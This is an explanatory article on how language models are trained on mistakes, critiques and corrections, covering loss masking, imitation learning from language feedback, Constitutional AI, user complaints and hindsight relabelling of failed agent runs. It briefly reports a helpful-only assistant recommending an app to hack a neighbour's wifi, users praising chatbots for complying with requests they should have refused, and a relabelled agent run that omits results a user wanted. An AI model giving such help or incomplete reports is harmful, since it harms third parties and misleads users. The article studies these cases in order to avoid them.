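# Training language models on critiques, corrections and described mistakes

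## What does a model learn from when it is trained on a mistake?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers mostly improve them by giving them good answers to imitate, but models can also be trained on records of mistakes, such as a wrong answer followed by a written criticism and an improved version. Researchers have done this since at least 2016. Their methods differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests, and some of the models got worse. The result depends a lot on which words of the record the model has to predict and which it only reads.

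Suppose a model is given the task (x) of working out what 12 pens cost if three pens cost 2 pounds. Its first answer, 12 x 2 = 24, is the attempt (y0). A critique (f) is any text that points out what is wrong with an attempt or states that it is right. Here, the critique is that the price is for three pens. The correction (y1) is the improved answer that follows, 4 x 2 = 8. Researchers call a correction a refinement when a person or a model produced it from feedback.

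### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, so the loss is 2.30 if that probability was 10 per cent and about 0.11 if it was 90 per cent. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss a little smaller, which makes that token a little more likely after the same text. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so it treats "12 x 2 = 24" and "4 x 2 = 8" the same way as answers to the question about pens.

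Pretraining raises the probability of every token in an enormous collection of documents. If a teacher has posted a pupil's wrong sum on a web page and explained the mistake, pretraining raises the probability of the wrong sum, the teacher's remarks and the right sum alike. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not much use as an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of document.

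Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given requests. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but the learning rate is typically ten to a hundred times lower, so the adjustments are smaller. For an assistant, the texts are usually chat transcripts. Software turns each conversation into one sequence, with special markers that identify the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

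### Context and target tokens

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant doesn't normally want it to get better at writing users' questions, so the usual practice is loss masking, which sets the loss to zero on chosen tokens but leaves them in place for the model to read. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a loss on prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Masked tokens serve as context, which means they affect every later prediction, but training does not directly make them more likely. The tokens that keep their loss are the target tokens.

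The choice of which turns to put the loss on matters little for a single question with a good answer, but it matters a great deal when the transcript contains a mistake. Suppose the pen record is a chat in which the user asks, the assistant answers 24, the user objects and the assistant answers 8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common conventions for longer conversations. One puts the loss only on the assistant's final turn, so the model learns to answer 8 after an objection. The other masks the user's turns and puts the loss on everything the assistant wrote, so the model also learns to answer 24 to the original question. The transcript is identical in both cases, and a setting in the training software determines whether the model learns to produce the error or only reads it as context.

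### Scores, and text from the model itself

SFT can only raise the probability of its target tokens, while reinforcement learning can also lower the probability of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score may come from a reward model (a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers) or from a program that checks the result against a known solution. The score usually applies to the whole answer.

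Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that a score alone gives the model little information. In one widely used method, the model answers the same question several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's own score. Suppose four tries at the pens question yield one right answer, with a score of 1, and three wrong ones, with scores of 0. The average is 0.25, so every token of the right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and every token of the wrong ones gets −0.25, including the correct "2". If all four tries give the wrong answer 24, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. In both cases, the score doesn't show that the mistake was in the pack of three, but the critique does.

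Unlike many collections of mistakes, reinforcement learning uses text written by the model being trained. Researchers call such data on-policy. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) spells out the strict sense, which requires text from the model in its current state. Text from a person, another model or last week's version of the same model is off-policy, so on-policy text becomes off-policy as training continues.

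A good solution shows a model how to continue only from the steps it contains. Once a model has written "12 x", a correct solution that begins "4 x" doesn't show it what to write next. Song and Zheng trace this concern to older work on imitation learning, which found that a learner with a small error rate ε on the expert's own path can, in the worst case, fall behind the expert by an amount of order εT² over T steps, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations where more mistakes are likely. A record of mistakes could in principle provide the missing guidance, but the mistakes often come from models other than the one being trained. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) gathered wrong solutions from half a dozen models, including GPT-4, and used the mixture to fine-tune models of the open LLaMA family.

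### Six ways to train on one record

The pen record can enter training in at least six ways.

| Training format | Context (the model only reads it) | Target (training makes it likelier) |
|---|---|---|
| Task to correction | Pens cost 2 pounds for three; what do 12 cost? | 4 x 2 = 8 |
| Task, attempt and critique to correction | The task; 12 x 2 = 24; the price is per three pens | 4 x 2 = 8 |
| Task and attempt to critique | The task; 12 x 2 = 24 | The price is per three pens |
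| Task to the whole sequence | The task | 12 x 2 = 24; the price is per three pens; 4 x 2 = 8 |
| Relabelled task to attempt | Pens cost 2 pounds *each*; what do 12 cost? | 12 x 2 = 24 |
| Matching the model's own feedback-informed predictions | The task and the attempt up to the current token | No fixed words: the probabilities that the same model gives at that point when it can also read the critique |

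A line of arithmetic connects several of these. The log-probability of the whole record, given the task, splits into three parts:

log p(y0, f, y1 | x) = log p(y0 | x) + log p(f | x, y0) + log p(y1 | x, y0, f)

Training on the whole sequence raises all three parts, including the leftmost, which is the probability of making the mistake. Training on the critique alone trains only the middle part, and training on the correction with everything else as context trains only the last. A user wants the model to go straight from the question to the right answer, but the probability of that, log p(y1 | x), is not one of the three parts. Only the format that runs from task to correction trains it directly. The other formats can affect it indirectly, because the same parameters produce all these probabilities and changing one tends to change the rest. Only experiments can show in which direction.

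Published methods use variations of these formats. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) used the attempt and the critique to produce a refinement, then fine-tuned on only the task and the refinement, so neither the mistake nor the criticism appears in the training text. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) trained a single model on several tasks, masking every token except those a human had written as a demonstration. For the critique task, the source passage, its topic and the criticised answer were all context. According to *RL4F* (2023), that same model answered, criticised and refined. *RL4F* trained a small separate critic and left the large answering model unchanged.

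Critique fine-tuning (CFT), from Wang, Yue and Chen's *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), is the purest example of using a critique as the training target. The model is given a question and a possibly wrong answer, and learns to write an assessment of the answer. An and colleagues also include the wrong solution as context, but their target is longer because it identifies the faulty step, explains the error and then solves the problem correctly.

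The best-known example for whole sequences is probably *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023). Each training text contains a bad answer after the word "Bad" and a good answer after the word "Good". Liu and colleagues train the model on both answers but mask the feedback words, because they report that a loss on those words hinders later generation. Wang and colleagues do the reverse, training on the feedback and masking the answers, though both groups would describe their method as learning from feedback.

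The relabelled format turns a wrong answer into a valid example by changing the question to one that the answer fits. For instance, 24 pounds is the wrong price for twelve pens at 2 pounds for three, but it becomes correct if the question is changed to say that the pens are 2 pounds each. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a script to rewrite the instruction according to whether the answer was correct, and then apply ordinary supervised training.

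Self-distillation from feedback, the last format in the table, has no written target. Hübotter and colleagues have the model make an attempt, then run the same model over that attempt with the critique added to its context. The model may strongly favour "12" as the opening token at first, but would probably put more weight on "4" once the critique is in its context. Training moves the predictions made without the critique towards those made with it, token by token, so the correction applies where the two differ and leaves the sound parts of the attempt largely unchanged.

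### The central difficulty

Raising the probability of a text that contains an error can raise the probability of the error. Yet a model trained only on error-free text may not learn to recognise or repair errors. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, discuss both problems for what they call retry data, solutions in which a wrong step is followed immediately by its correction. A model trained to predict every token of such a solution might learn to take the wrong step. Masking the wrong step could prevent this, but they ask whether training would then reduce to training on correct solutions. Masking is also much harder when errors and repairs alternate within a single solution than when a wrong solution is separate from its correction and can be masked in one block.

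In theory, masking the mistake is not quite the same as training on the correct part of the record alone. The model still learns to produce "4 x 2 = 8" after reading "12 x 2 = 24" and an objection, which is a different skill from producing it without that context. How useful this skill is depends on how often the model needs it. An assistant needs it often, because users frequently contradict it, while a model answering an exam question needs it only if it makes a mistake and notices it.

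Liu and colleagues argue that training only on well-rated answers may limit a model's ability to identify and correct errors. But these two abilities need to be considered separately. Ye and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on correct solutions needed only very light fine-tuning to detect wrong steps, while the ability to correct them was much harder to add after pretraining.

Some mistakes are also more useful than others. Di, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* that models soon learn to avoid obvious blunders and gain more from errors that stay close to a correct solution. The pen attempt is one of these, since its multiplication is correct and only one phrase is misread. A model would presumably also pick up this kind of error most easily if it were trained to produce it. Di and colleagues avoid this by using plausible wrong answers only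 as the rejected half of a pair, and training the model to make the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

### Early work: learning from replies

The first experiments showed both halves of the difficulty. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, built question-answering exercises in which a learner answers and a teacher replies in words, sometimes with a numerical reward. The experimenter set how often the answers in the training data were right. When one in ten was right and the teacher supplied the correct answer after each error, a network that imitated the recorded answers reached 37 per cent accuracy on a set of very simple stories, while a network that learned to predict the teacher's *reply* reached 96 per cent. On a version with no numerical reward, predicting the reply reached 98 per cent and copying only the rewarded answers reached 22 per cent.

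Weston's explanation is that predicting whether the teacher will approve requires working out the right answer. The stories were tiny and the wrong answers were spread evenly over the alternatives, which probably helped. On a related exercise with plain right-or-wrong replies, accuracy fell from 93 to 68 per cent when Weston made the learner favour one particular wrong answer. On questions about films, with one answer in ten right, prediction scored 57 per cent and imitation 29. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) applied the method online, with the learner updating as replies arrived, and found that if one sort of reply dominates, the learner can end up giving the same output whatever the input.

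*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) tested this on open-ended chat. The chatbot estimated whether its partner was satisfied and, if not, asked what it should have said. It then learned to predict the partner's answer. When tested on picking the right reply out of 20, a bot trained on 20,000 examples from human conversations was correct 30.3 per cent of the time. Adding 60,000 pieces of feedback raised this to 37.8 per cent, although nearly half of the feedback would have made no sense as a reply ("answer the question about having children!"). Adding about 33,000 of the bot's own replies as targets instead of the feedback lowered accuracy to 19.3 per cent, and using only the replies that seemed to have satisfied the partner still lowered it to 22.7 per cent. Feedback on a more recent version of the bot raised accuracy by 0.4 points more than feedback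 on an old one, an early sign that on-policy data matters.

These systems chose among ready-made replies, but by 2022 large models could write their own. By then, most work on human feedback asked people which of two outputs they preferred. Scheurer and colleagues argued that such a comparison conveys little information for the effort it takes, and instead described in plain language what was wrong with each of 100 summaries.

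## How can written feedback become training data?

Training a model to reproduce those 100 comments would have taught it to criticize summaries, so Scheurer and colleagues trained on the refined summaries instead. They later named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). It is probably the simplest way to turn a written comment into a training example, and much of the later work either copies it or tries to use the information it discards.

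### The procedure

ILF starts from the model's own attempt at a task. A person writes down what is wrong with the attempt. A language model then receives the task, the attempt and the comment, and writes several refinements. A scoring function picks one, and the developer fine-tunes the original model to produce that refinement from the task alone. The developer can then sample new attempts from the improved model and repeat the cycle. The person never has to write a good answer, and users of the finished model don't have to supply any feedback.

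In 2022 the refining model wrote 20 candidate refinements, and a program chose the one whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) was closest to that of the comment. This makes sense if the comment describes the ideal summary, as the researchers' own comments often did. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected comments from many hired annotators, and with these comments the same rule did no better than picking at random. They instead asked a model whether the new text incorporated the feedback and used its probability of answering "yes" as the score. Evaluators preferred the refinement chosen this way to a random one 56 per cent of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65 per cent, but that rule is specific to summaries.

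### Why train on the single best refinement?

Scheurer and colleagues derive the training step from a more general aim. Let R(y | x) measure the quality of answer y to task x. The ideal model would give better answers more often, according to the target distribution

p\*(y | x) ∝ exp(β R(y | x))

where β controls how much quality counts. At β = 0 all answers are equally likely, and at a very large β almost all the probability goes to the best one. Training should bring the model's own distribution π close to this target. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, measures how far apart they are:

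KL(p\*, π) = Σ p\*(y | x) log p\*(y | x) − Σ p\*(y | x) log π(y | x)

Training can only change the second sum, so minimising the divergence means minimising −Σ p\*(y | x) log π(y | x), which is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss averaged over answers drawn from the target. But we can't draw answers from the target, because that would require scoring every possible text.

Importance sampling gets round this by drawing from some other distribution q, called the proposal, and correcting for the difference with a weight:

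loss = −Σ q(y | x) · [p\*(y | x) / q(y | x)] · log π(y | x)

The two q's cancel, so the sum has the same value as before, but a handful of samples from q now suffices to estimate it. The estimate is better the more q resembles the target, and this is where the feedback comes in. A sample from ILF's proposal is a refinement, which depends on an attempt and a comment:

q(y1 | x) = Σ π(y0 | x) · p(f | x, y0) · r(y1 | x, y0, f)

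Here r is the refining model, and the sum runs over every attempt the model might have made and every comment a person might have written about it. Nobody can compute that either. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is constant, in other words that all the sampled refinements are about equally likely under the proposal. Their reason is that good human feedback makes the samples equally good, which is a claim about quality and doesn't really establish anything about probability. With the assumption in place, the weight of refinement i depends only on the scores:

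w_i = exp(β R_i) / Σ_j exp(β R_j)

If three refinements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their weights are 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22 when β is 1, and 0.73, 0.27 and less than 0.01 when β is 10. Scheurer and colleagues let β go to infinity, which gives the top-scoring refinement, y1\*, a weight of 1 and the others 0. The loss then reduces to −log π(y1\* | x), which is plain fine-tuning on y1\*.

This last step makes the assumption about q matter less. As β grows, differences in the exponential term outweigh any fixed differences in q, so the highest-scoring candidate is selected even if the candidates were not equally likely. But this also weakens a claimed advantage of ILF over reinforcement learning, that it aims for a varied set of good answers and not just the one with the highest reward. With infinite β, the target includes more than one answer only if there is a tie for the top score. The score also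 comes from a model that judges whether the refinement follows the comment, so a refinement that follows a bad comment scores well.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

This works only if the refining model can act on a comment. Scheurer and colleagues tested this ability by giving models sentences containing up to ten offensive words and an instruction to remove up to three specific ones. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time. The version with 6.7 billion did so 8.2 per cent of the time, and two smaller ones less than 2 per cent. After that, the researchers used only the largest models.

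In the 2022 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 100 refinements and tested it on 100 new Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred its summary to the one by the post's author 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the unrefined first attempts. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

The 2023 experiment was fifty times larger. For each of 5,000 posts, an annotator described the most important shortcoming of a model's summary and also wrote an ideal summary. The study could therefore compare learning from refinements with learning from good human answers, which the first study did not do. The new human summaries were also harder to beat, since evaluators preferred them to the Reddit authors' own 72 per cent of the time. Against the new summaries, the model trained on refinements won 31.3 per cent of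 comparisons, the model trained on human summaries 28.9 per cent, and the model trained on first attempts 27.3 per cent. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 that had written the first attempts won 22.5 per cent. The gap between the top two is about as large as its standard error, though training on refinements also did better than training on human summaries with 100 and 1,000 examples. With only 100 examples, ILF did worse than the instruction-tuned model, which reverses the 2022 result. Scheurer and colleagues suspect this was because the annotators' comments were more varied.

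It is odd that worse summaries should make better training data. One explanation is that the refinements came from a model closely related to the one being trained, and GPT-3 did assign them higher probability than the human summaries. But Scheurer and colleagues found that training on the refinements changed the model more than training on the human summaries did, although this explanation implies a smaller change. The result surprised them and remains unexplained.

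They also checked how much the comments contributed. A model told to improve its summary, with no comment, beat its first attempt 59.4 per cent of the time. Adding the comment raised this to 63.9 per cent, and choosing the best of five refinements raised it to 69.1 per cent. A large part of the improvement therefore needed no human criticism. The chosen refinements dealt with the annotator's main point only 57.4 per cent of the time.

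The best result came from combining comments with comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues fitted a reward model to the annotators' choices between pairs of summaries, had the ILF model write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one the reward model rated highest. Evaluators in a separate evaluation preferred that summary to the human reference 50.8 per cent of the time. However, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 with the same selection method, and without any ILF, already beat every fine-tuned model. Much of the hybrid's success therefore comes from selecting the best of 64 summaries, and the model has to write all 64 each time someone uses it.

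### Repairing programs

With code, no model has to judge the refinements, because a computer can test them. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model for writing programs, on a benchmark of 974 short Python exercises. The score R is 1 if a program passes the exercise's tests and 0 if it fails.

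CodeGen failed all 30 of its tries on about a third of the exercises. For each of these, annotators picked a wrong program that looked easy to fix, explained the bug and wrote a minimal repair. In one exercise, the task was to sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, including any negative ones. The annotator pointed this out and added one line that removes every number not above zero. On average, annotating an example took 27 minutes and cost 23 dollars.

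Before fine-tuning, CodeGen could barely use such comments. Given one worked example and ten tries, it repaired 13.8 per cent of the programs. This fell to 4.0 per cent when Chen and colleagues paired each program with a comment about a different program, so the content of the comments mattered. They then fine-tuned a copy of CodeGen on only 44 records of program, comment and repair, and this copy found a working repair for 78 of 128 other exercises. A model of 6 billion parameters can evidently learn to follow comments, and the size threshold in the word-removal test probably reflects how little the small GPT-3 models had learned about following instructions.

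Chen and colleagues trained the final model on the 78 repaired programs. They compared it with models trained on other solutions by measuring how many of 100 test exercises each model solved.

| Fine-tuning data | Solved in one try (%) | Solved within ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Repairs written by people | 33 | 68 |
| Refinements from human comments (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
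| Comments and refinements from InstructGPT, one example in its prompt | 19 | 55 |
| Comments and refinements from InstructGPT, two examples | 25 | 59 |

The difference between refinements and human repairs is too small to mean much with 100 exercises. The 22 per cent for the benchmark's own solutions is more striking, because those solutions are correct and training on them still left the model slightly worse at solving an exercise in one try. Chen and colleagues found that more of these solutions than of the repairs were programs to which CodeGen assigned very low probability. Both kinds of repair make small changes to CodeGen's own code, so they show the model how to get from what it would have written to a program that works.

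The results for InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, are harder to interpret because it replaced both the human commenters and the trained refiner. Its comments were certainly worse. In a sample of 50, 14 per cent stated that a broken program needed no changes and 8 per cent were irrelevant. Human comments covered 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's, although the refiner succeeded less often when a comment mentioned more bugs. Chen and colleagues count 122 human comments, which excludes the 50 whose refinements never passed the tests.

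### When a model writes the feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic deliberately replaced the human commenter with the model itself. In the first stage of their method, they take an assistant trained only to be helpful and give it a prompt meant to elicit something harmful. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. They then give the assistant a fixed instruction to identify how its answer was harmful, and it replies that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the hacking.

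Each pair of instructions forms a principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 of them, the "constitution", and drew one at random for each round. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the prompts and the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would stay useful. As in ILF, the training text includes neither the harmful attempt nor the critique. But ILF selects among rival revisions, while this method relies on repeated rewriting to improve them. A second stage uses reinforcement learning.

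Crowdworkers judged the revised model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on harmlessness, and less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without a critique. Including the critique made small models' revisions more harmless, as scored by a reward model, but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers read critiques by their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found many of them inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. They kept the critique step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

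Criticism may still help large models despite this result. Here the instruction to revise already asks the model to remove harmful content, so the critique adds little. An annotator who points out that a program wrongly counts negative numbers gives the model information it lacked. The recipe is still in use. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) fine-tunes on the prompt and the revised answer alone, and instructs the reviser not to refer to the first answer. Anthropic has also rewritten ethical advice, an experiment discussed later under the question of whether explanations help.

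### Complaints from users

Chatbot users write feedback without being paid. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5 per cent of the messages, users tried an earlier request again and included some feedback. Only 1.25 per cent were praise.

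Jin and colleagues have Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrite its answer in light of the user's next message. They then train it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original answer. The training data therefore keeps the original answer as an example of what to avoid but omits the user's complaint. Training raised the model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, as scored by a judge model, from 32.5 per cent to 52.0 per cent. A control model trained on answers rewritten from scratch, without the complaint, reached 46.3 per cent. As with the summaries, most of the gain came without the comment. Supervised fine-tuning on the same rewrites did worse than DPO, and the method gained only 2.5 points when they stopped filtering out poor examples.

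They also simulated users who tell the model which step of a mathematical solution looks wrong but don't explain how to fix it. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. They don't report a version with rewrites from scratch for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the hint contributed.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) reported less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They took conversations in which users had complained, mostly about weaker models, and had the stronger GPT-4o-mini either rewrite the answer using the complaint or answer the original request from scratch. A reward model preferred the rewrite to the new answer in only 48 per cent of cases when shown the complaint, and in 19 per cent when not. Both versions generally beat the original answer, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from the stronger model.

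Fine-tuning on rewrites gave mixed results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, it beat fine-tuning on fresh answers in three of four comparisons and tied in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it did worse in all four, once by 20 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. They also warn against treating praise as a sign of a good answer, because users often praised a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

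Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the judges are at fault, not the feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without a comment about the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 per cent of the errors without the comment and 95.6 per cent with it. On complaints from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's rose from 26 to 53 per cent.

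The next comparison included only cases where the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. A stronger model judged which answer was better without seeing the complaint. It should have chosen the repaired answer every time, but with real complaints it did so in 34 per cent of the cases from Gemini and 54 per cent of those from Qwen, counting ties as failures. Judging was less accurate on errors that a capable model couldn't fix unaided, and the unrepaired answers often had better style. A model's preferences could therefore mislead developers who use them to decide whether feedback is worth collecting.

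The argument is convincing for the planted errors. For the real complaints, it depends on another model's judgements of which answers had fixed the problem, and these agreed only weakly with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The argument also explains Liu and colleagues' 19 per cent better than their 48 per cent, because the judge was shown the complaint in the second case. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this.

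Specific comments help more than vague ones. Gemini's success rate rose by 3.4 points when Don-Yehiya and colleagues told it only that its answer contained a problem, and by 9.3 points when the comment explained the fix. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) reports a similar test on translating English requirements into a formal logic of time. Replacing informative comments with "incorrect, try again" lowered four models' accuracy by 9.6 to 26.5 points.

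Users also leave a lot unsaid. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with AI models and privately noted their reactions. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the messages revealed only 450. A small model trained with DPO on rewrites based on the notes scored 48.1 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 43.6 per cent when the rewrites were based on the messages. Because the notes revealed more complaints, the gain may be due to the number of examples as much as to their content.

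### What the training pair leaves out

A rewrite responds to both the user's request and their complaint, but ILF trains the model on the rewrite paired with the request alone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right rewrite for that user, but a model fine-tuned on it learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that only 47.9 per cent of the real complaints they examined applied to all users with the same request. Training on such user-specific rewrites could well be what went wrong for Liu and colleagues on WildBench. Jin, Xu and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a summary of the user's known preferences to the context, which gives the model some basis for answering the same request differently for different users.

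The pair also doesn't show where the mistake was. In the repaired program that sums three positive numbers, only one line is new, and CodeGen would have written the rest anyway. Fine-tuning weights every token equally, and nothing marks the new line as the correction or explains why it is there. The model has to learn this from many such examples. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) keeps this information through a form of self-distillation that uses the user's reply to adjust individual words of the original answer.

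Third, the final model gets no practice in using criticism. Chen and colleagues' refiner learned to use comments to correct outputs, but their final model never saw any comments. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from early methods, which kept only the improved output, to later ones, which leave the critique in the context so that the model learns how criticism leads to a correction.

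Discarding the comment before training limits the damage a wrong comment can do. InstructGPT often repaired a program correctly after misdescribing the bug, and only programs that passed the tests were kept. Constitutional AI likewise got usable revisions from overstated critiques. A model that trains with the critique in its context is less protected from such errors, and Tayal and colleagues warn that it may learn to follow wrong critiques as readily as right ones.

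## How can a failed attempt be relabelled as a useful example?

Hindsight relabelling, unlike ILF, keeps the failed attempt word for word and changes the request to fit it. The idea comes from robotics, where a robot may practise for a long time without ever succeeding.

### Treating a miss as the goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learns little from this except that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is a good example of how to hit the spot where the puck went.

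In this method, the network that controls the robot receives the goal, such as the place where a puck should stop, as part of its input. The training program stores each step of an episode twice, once with the intended goal and once with the place the puck actually reached as the goal. The second record is as accurate as the first, because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the puck slides.

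In one test, the task was to turn a string of zeros and ones into a target string by flipping one digit at a time, and only an exact match counted as success. A standard algorithm could solve this for strings of up to 13 digits, or 50 with relabelling. A simulated robot arm learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly with relabelling, while the same algorithm without it learned none of the three tasks. The best substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same episode, and the worst were positions picked at random from all of training.

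Relabelling is harder with language models for two reasons. First, a robot's final position can serve directly as the new goal, but someone has to work out which request a piece of text would satisfy. Second, Andrychowicz and colleagues used an algorithm that also learns from the failure under the original goal, whereas supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate the attempt, including any detours.

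### Finding a request that fits

Suppose a model is asked the price of 12 pens sold at three for 2 pounds, and it answers 24 pounds. That answer is right if the question is changed so that pens cost 2 pounds each. Training on this relabelled pair reinforces multiplying a quantity by a unit price, which the model could already do. It doesn't address the mistake of treating "three for 2 pounds" as "2 pounds each", because the new question has no pack of three. Relabelling mainly teaches what the attempt did well, so it should be most useful when a failed attempt contains a lot of good work.

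This is often the case with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels their failed runs. A program first discards runs with serious flaws, such as invented observations, and lists what the agent achieved in the rest. GPT-4o-mini then writes a new request from the list. The new request must sound like it came from a real user, match the original request in complexity without mentioning it, and assert nothing that the run doesn't support.

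Ding calls a new goal ĝ valid for a run τ if it meets two conditions. The observations in τ must support every factual claim that ĝ implies, and two judge models must each have a confidence of at least θ that τ is a successful demonstration of ĝ:

c₁(ĝ, τ) ≥ θ and c₂(ĝ, τ) ≥ θ

GPT-4o-mini is the first judge and Qwen2.5-72B, from a different developer, is the second. A threshold of 0.5 worked best. However, if no request passes both judges in three tries, the procedure can accept one that only the first judge has rated, with a confidence as low as 0.8θ.

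The definition includes the judges' opinions, so it needs an outside check. Three annotators examined a sample of the accepted pairs and found 97.1 per cent valid on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, and 96.0 per cent on ToolBench, which tests the use of online services. With only the first judge, the figures were 94.1 and 92.3 per cent.

Ding then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 200 WebArena tasks that had played no part in collecting the data.

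| Training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9 |
| The same runs, each introduced as a failed attempt | 14.5 |
| Successful runs only | 17.8 |
| Full method, but with random requests | 20.4 |
| Full method, but without the confidence filter | 22.3 |
| Full method | 26.5 |

Training on failed runs improved the model even when the runs were paired with requests they didn't fulfil, presumably because they still show how to operate a website. More surprisingly, pairing them with random requests worked better than training on successes alone. Part of the gain therefore doesn't depend on a correct request, although correct requests added another 6.1 points.

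The full method also includes a round of DPO. Each pair contains the same run after two different requests, and training makes the run more likely after the new request than after the original one. Without this round the score was 24.0 per cent. The round probably helps because a model that learns to imitate a relabelled run might also produce it in response to the original request, where it is still a failure.

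### When the new request is a bad one

Relabelling a failed attempt with a goal it didn't achieve teaches the model the wrong lesson, as appears to happen in Ding's own example. A user asked which of a software project's open issues had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 with recent updates, and reported 8 open issues, none of them stale. The other three met the 30-day condition, although Ding says none did. The new request is for all open issues, with labels and dates. Both judges approved it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because the agent had retrieved all 11. But the agent reported only 8, so a model trained on this pair learns to leave out three of the issues the user wants.

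Without the confidence filter, annotators judged 15 per cent of the relabelled pairs invalid, compared with 2.9 per cent for the full method. But 38.7 per cent of the pairs the filter rejected on WebArena were valid.

A relabelled goal can fit the attempt and still be too trivial to teach the model anything. For example, 24 is a correct response to a request to name any number, but so is every other number. Andrychowicz and colleagues threw out starting positions in which the robot had already met its goal, and Ding's rule about complexity has a similar purpose. However, the easiest way to relabel a failed run as a success is to drop the condition it failed to meet. One user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that had vegan menus and was open after nine on Sundays. The relabelled request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and its opening hours.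 Requests like this give the model no practice with the hard conditions. The gains on unseen tasks suggest that the benefits outweigh this drawback, but they don't show whether the model got better at meeting difficult conditions.

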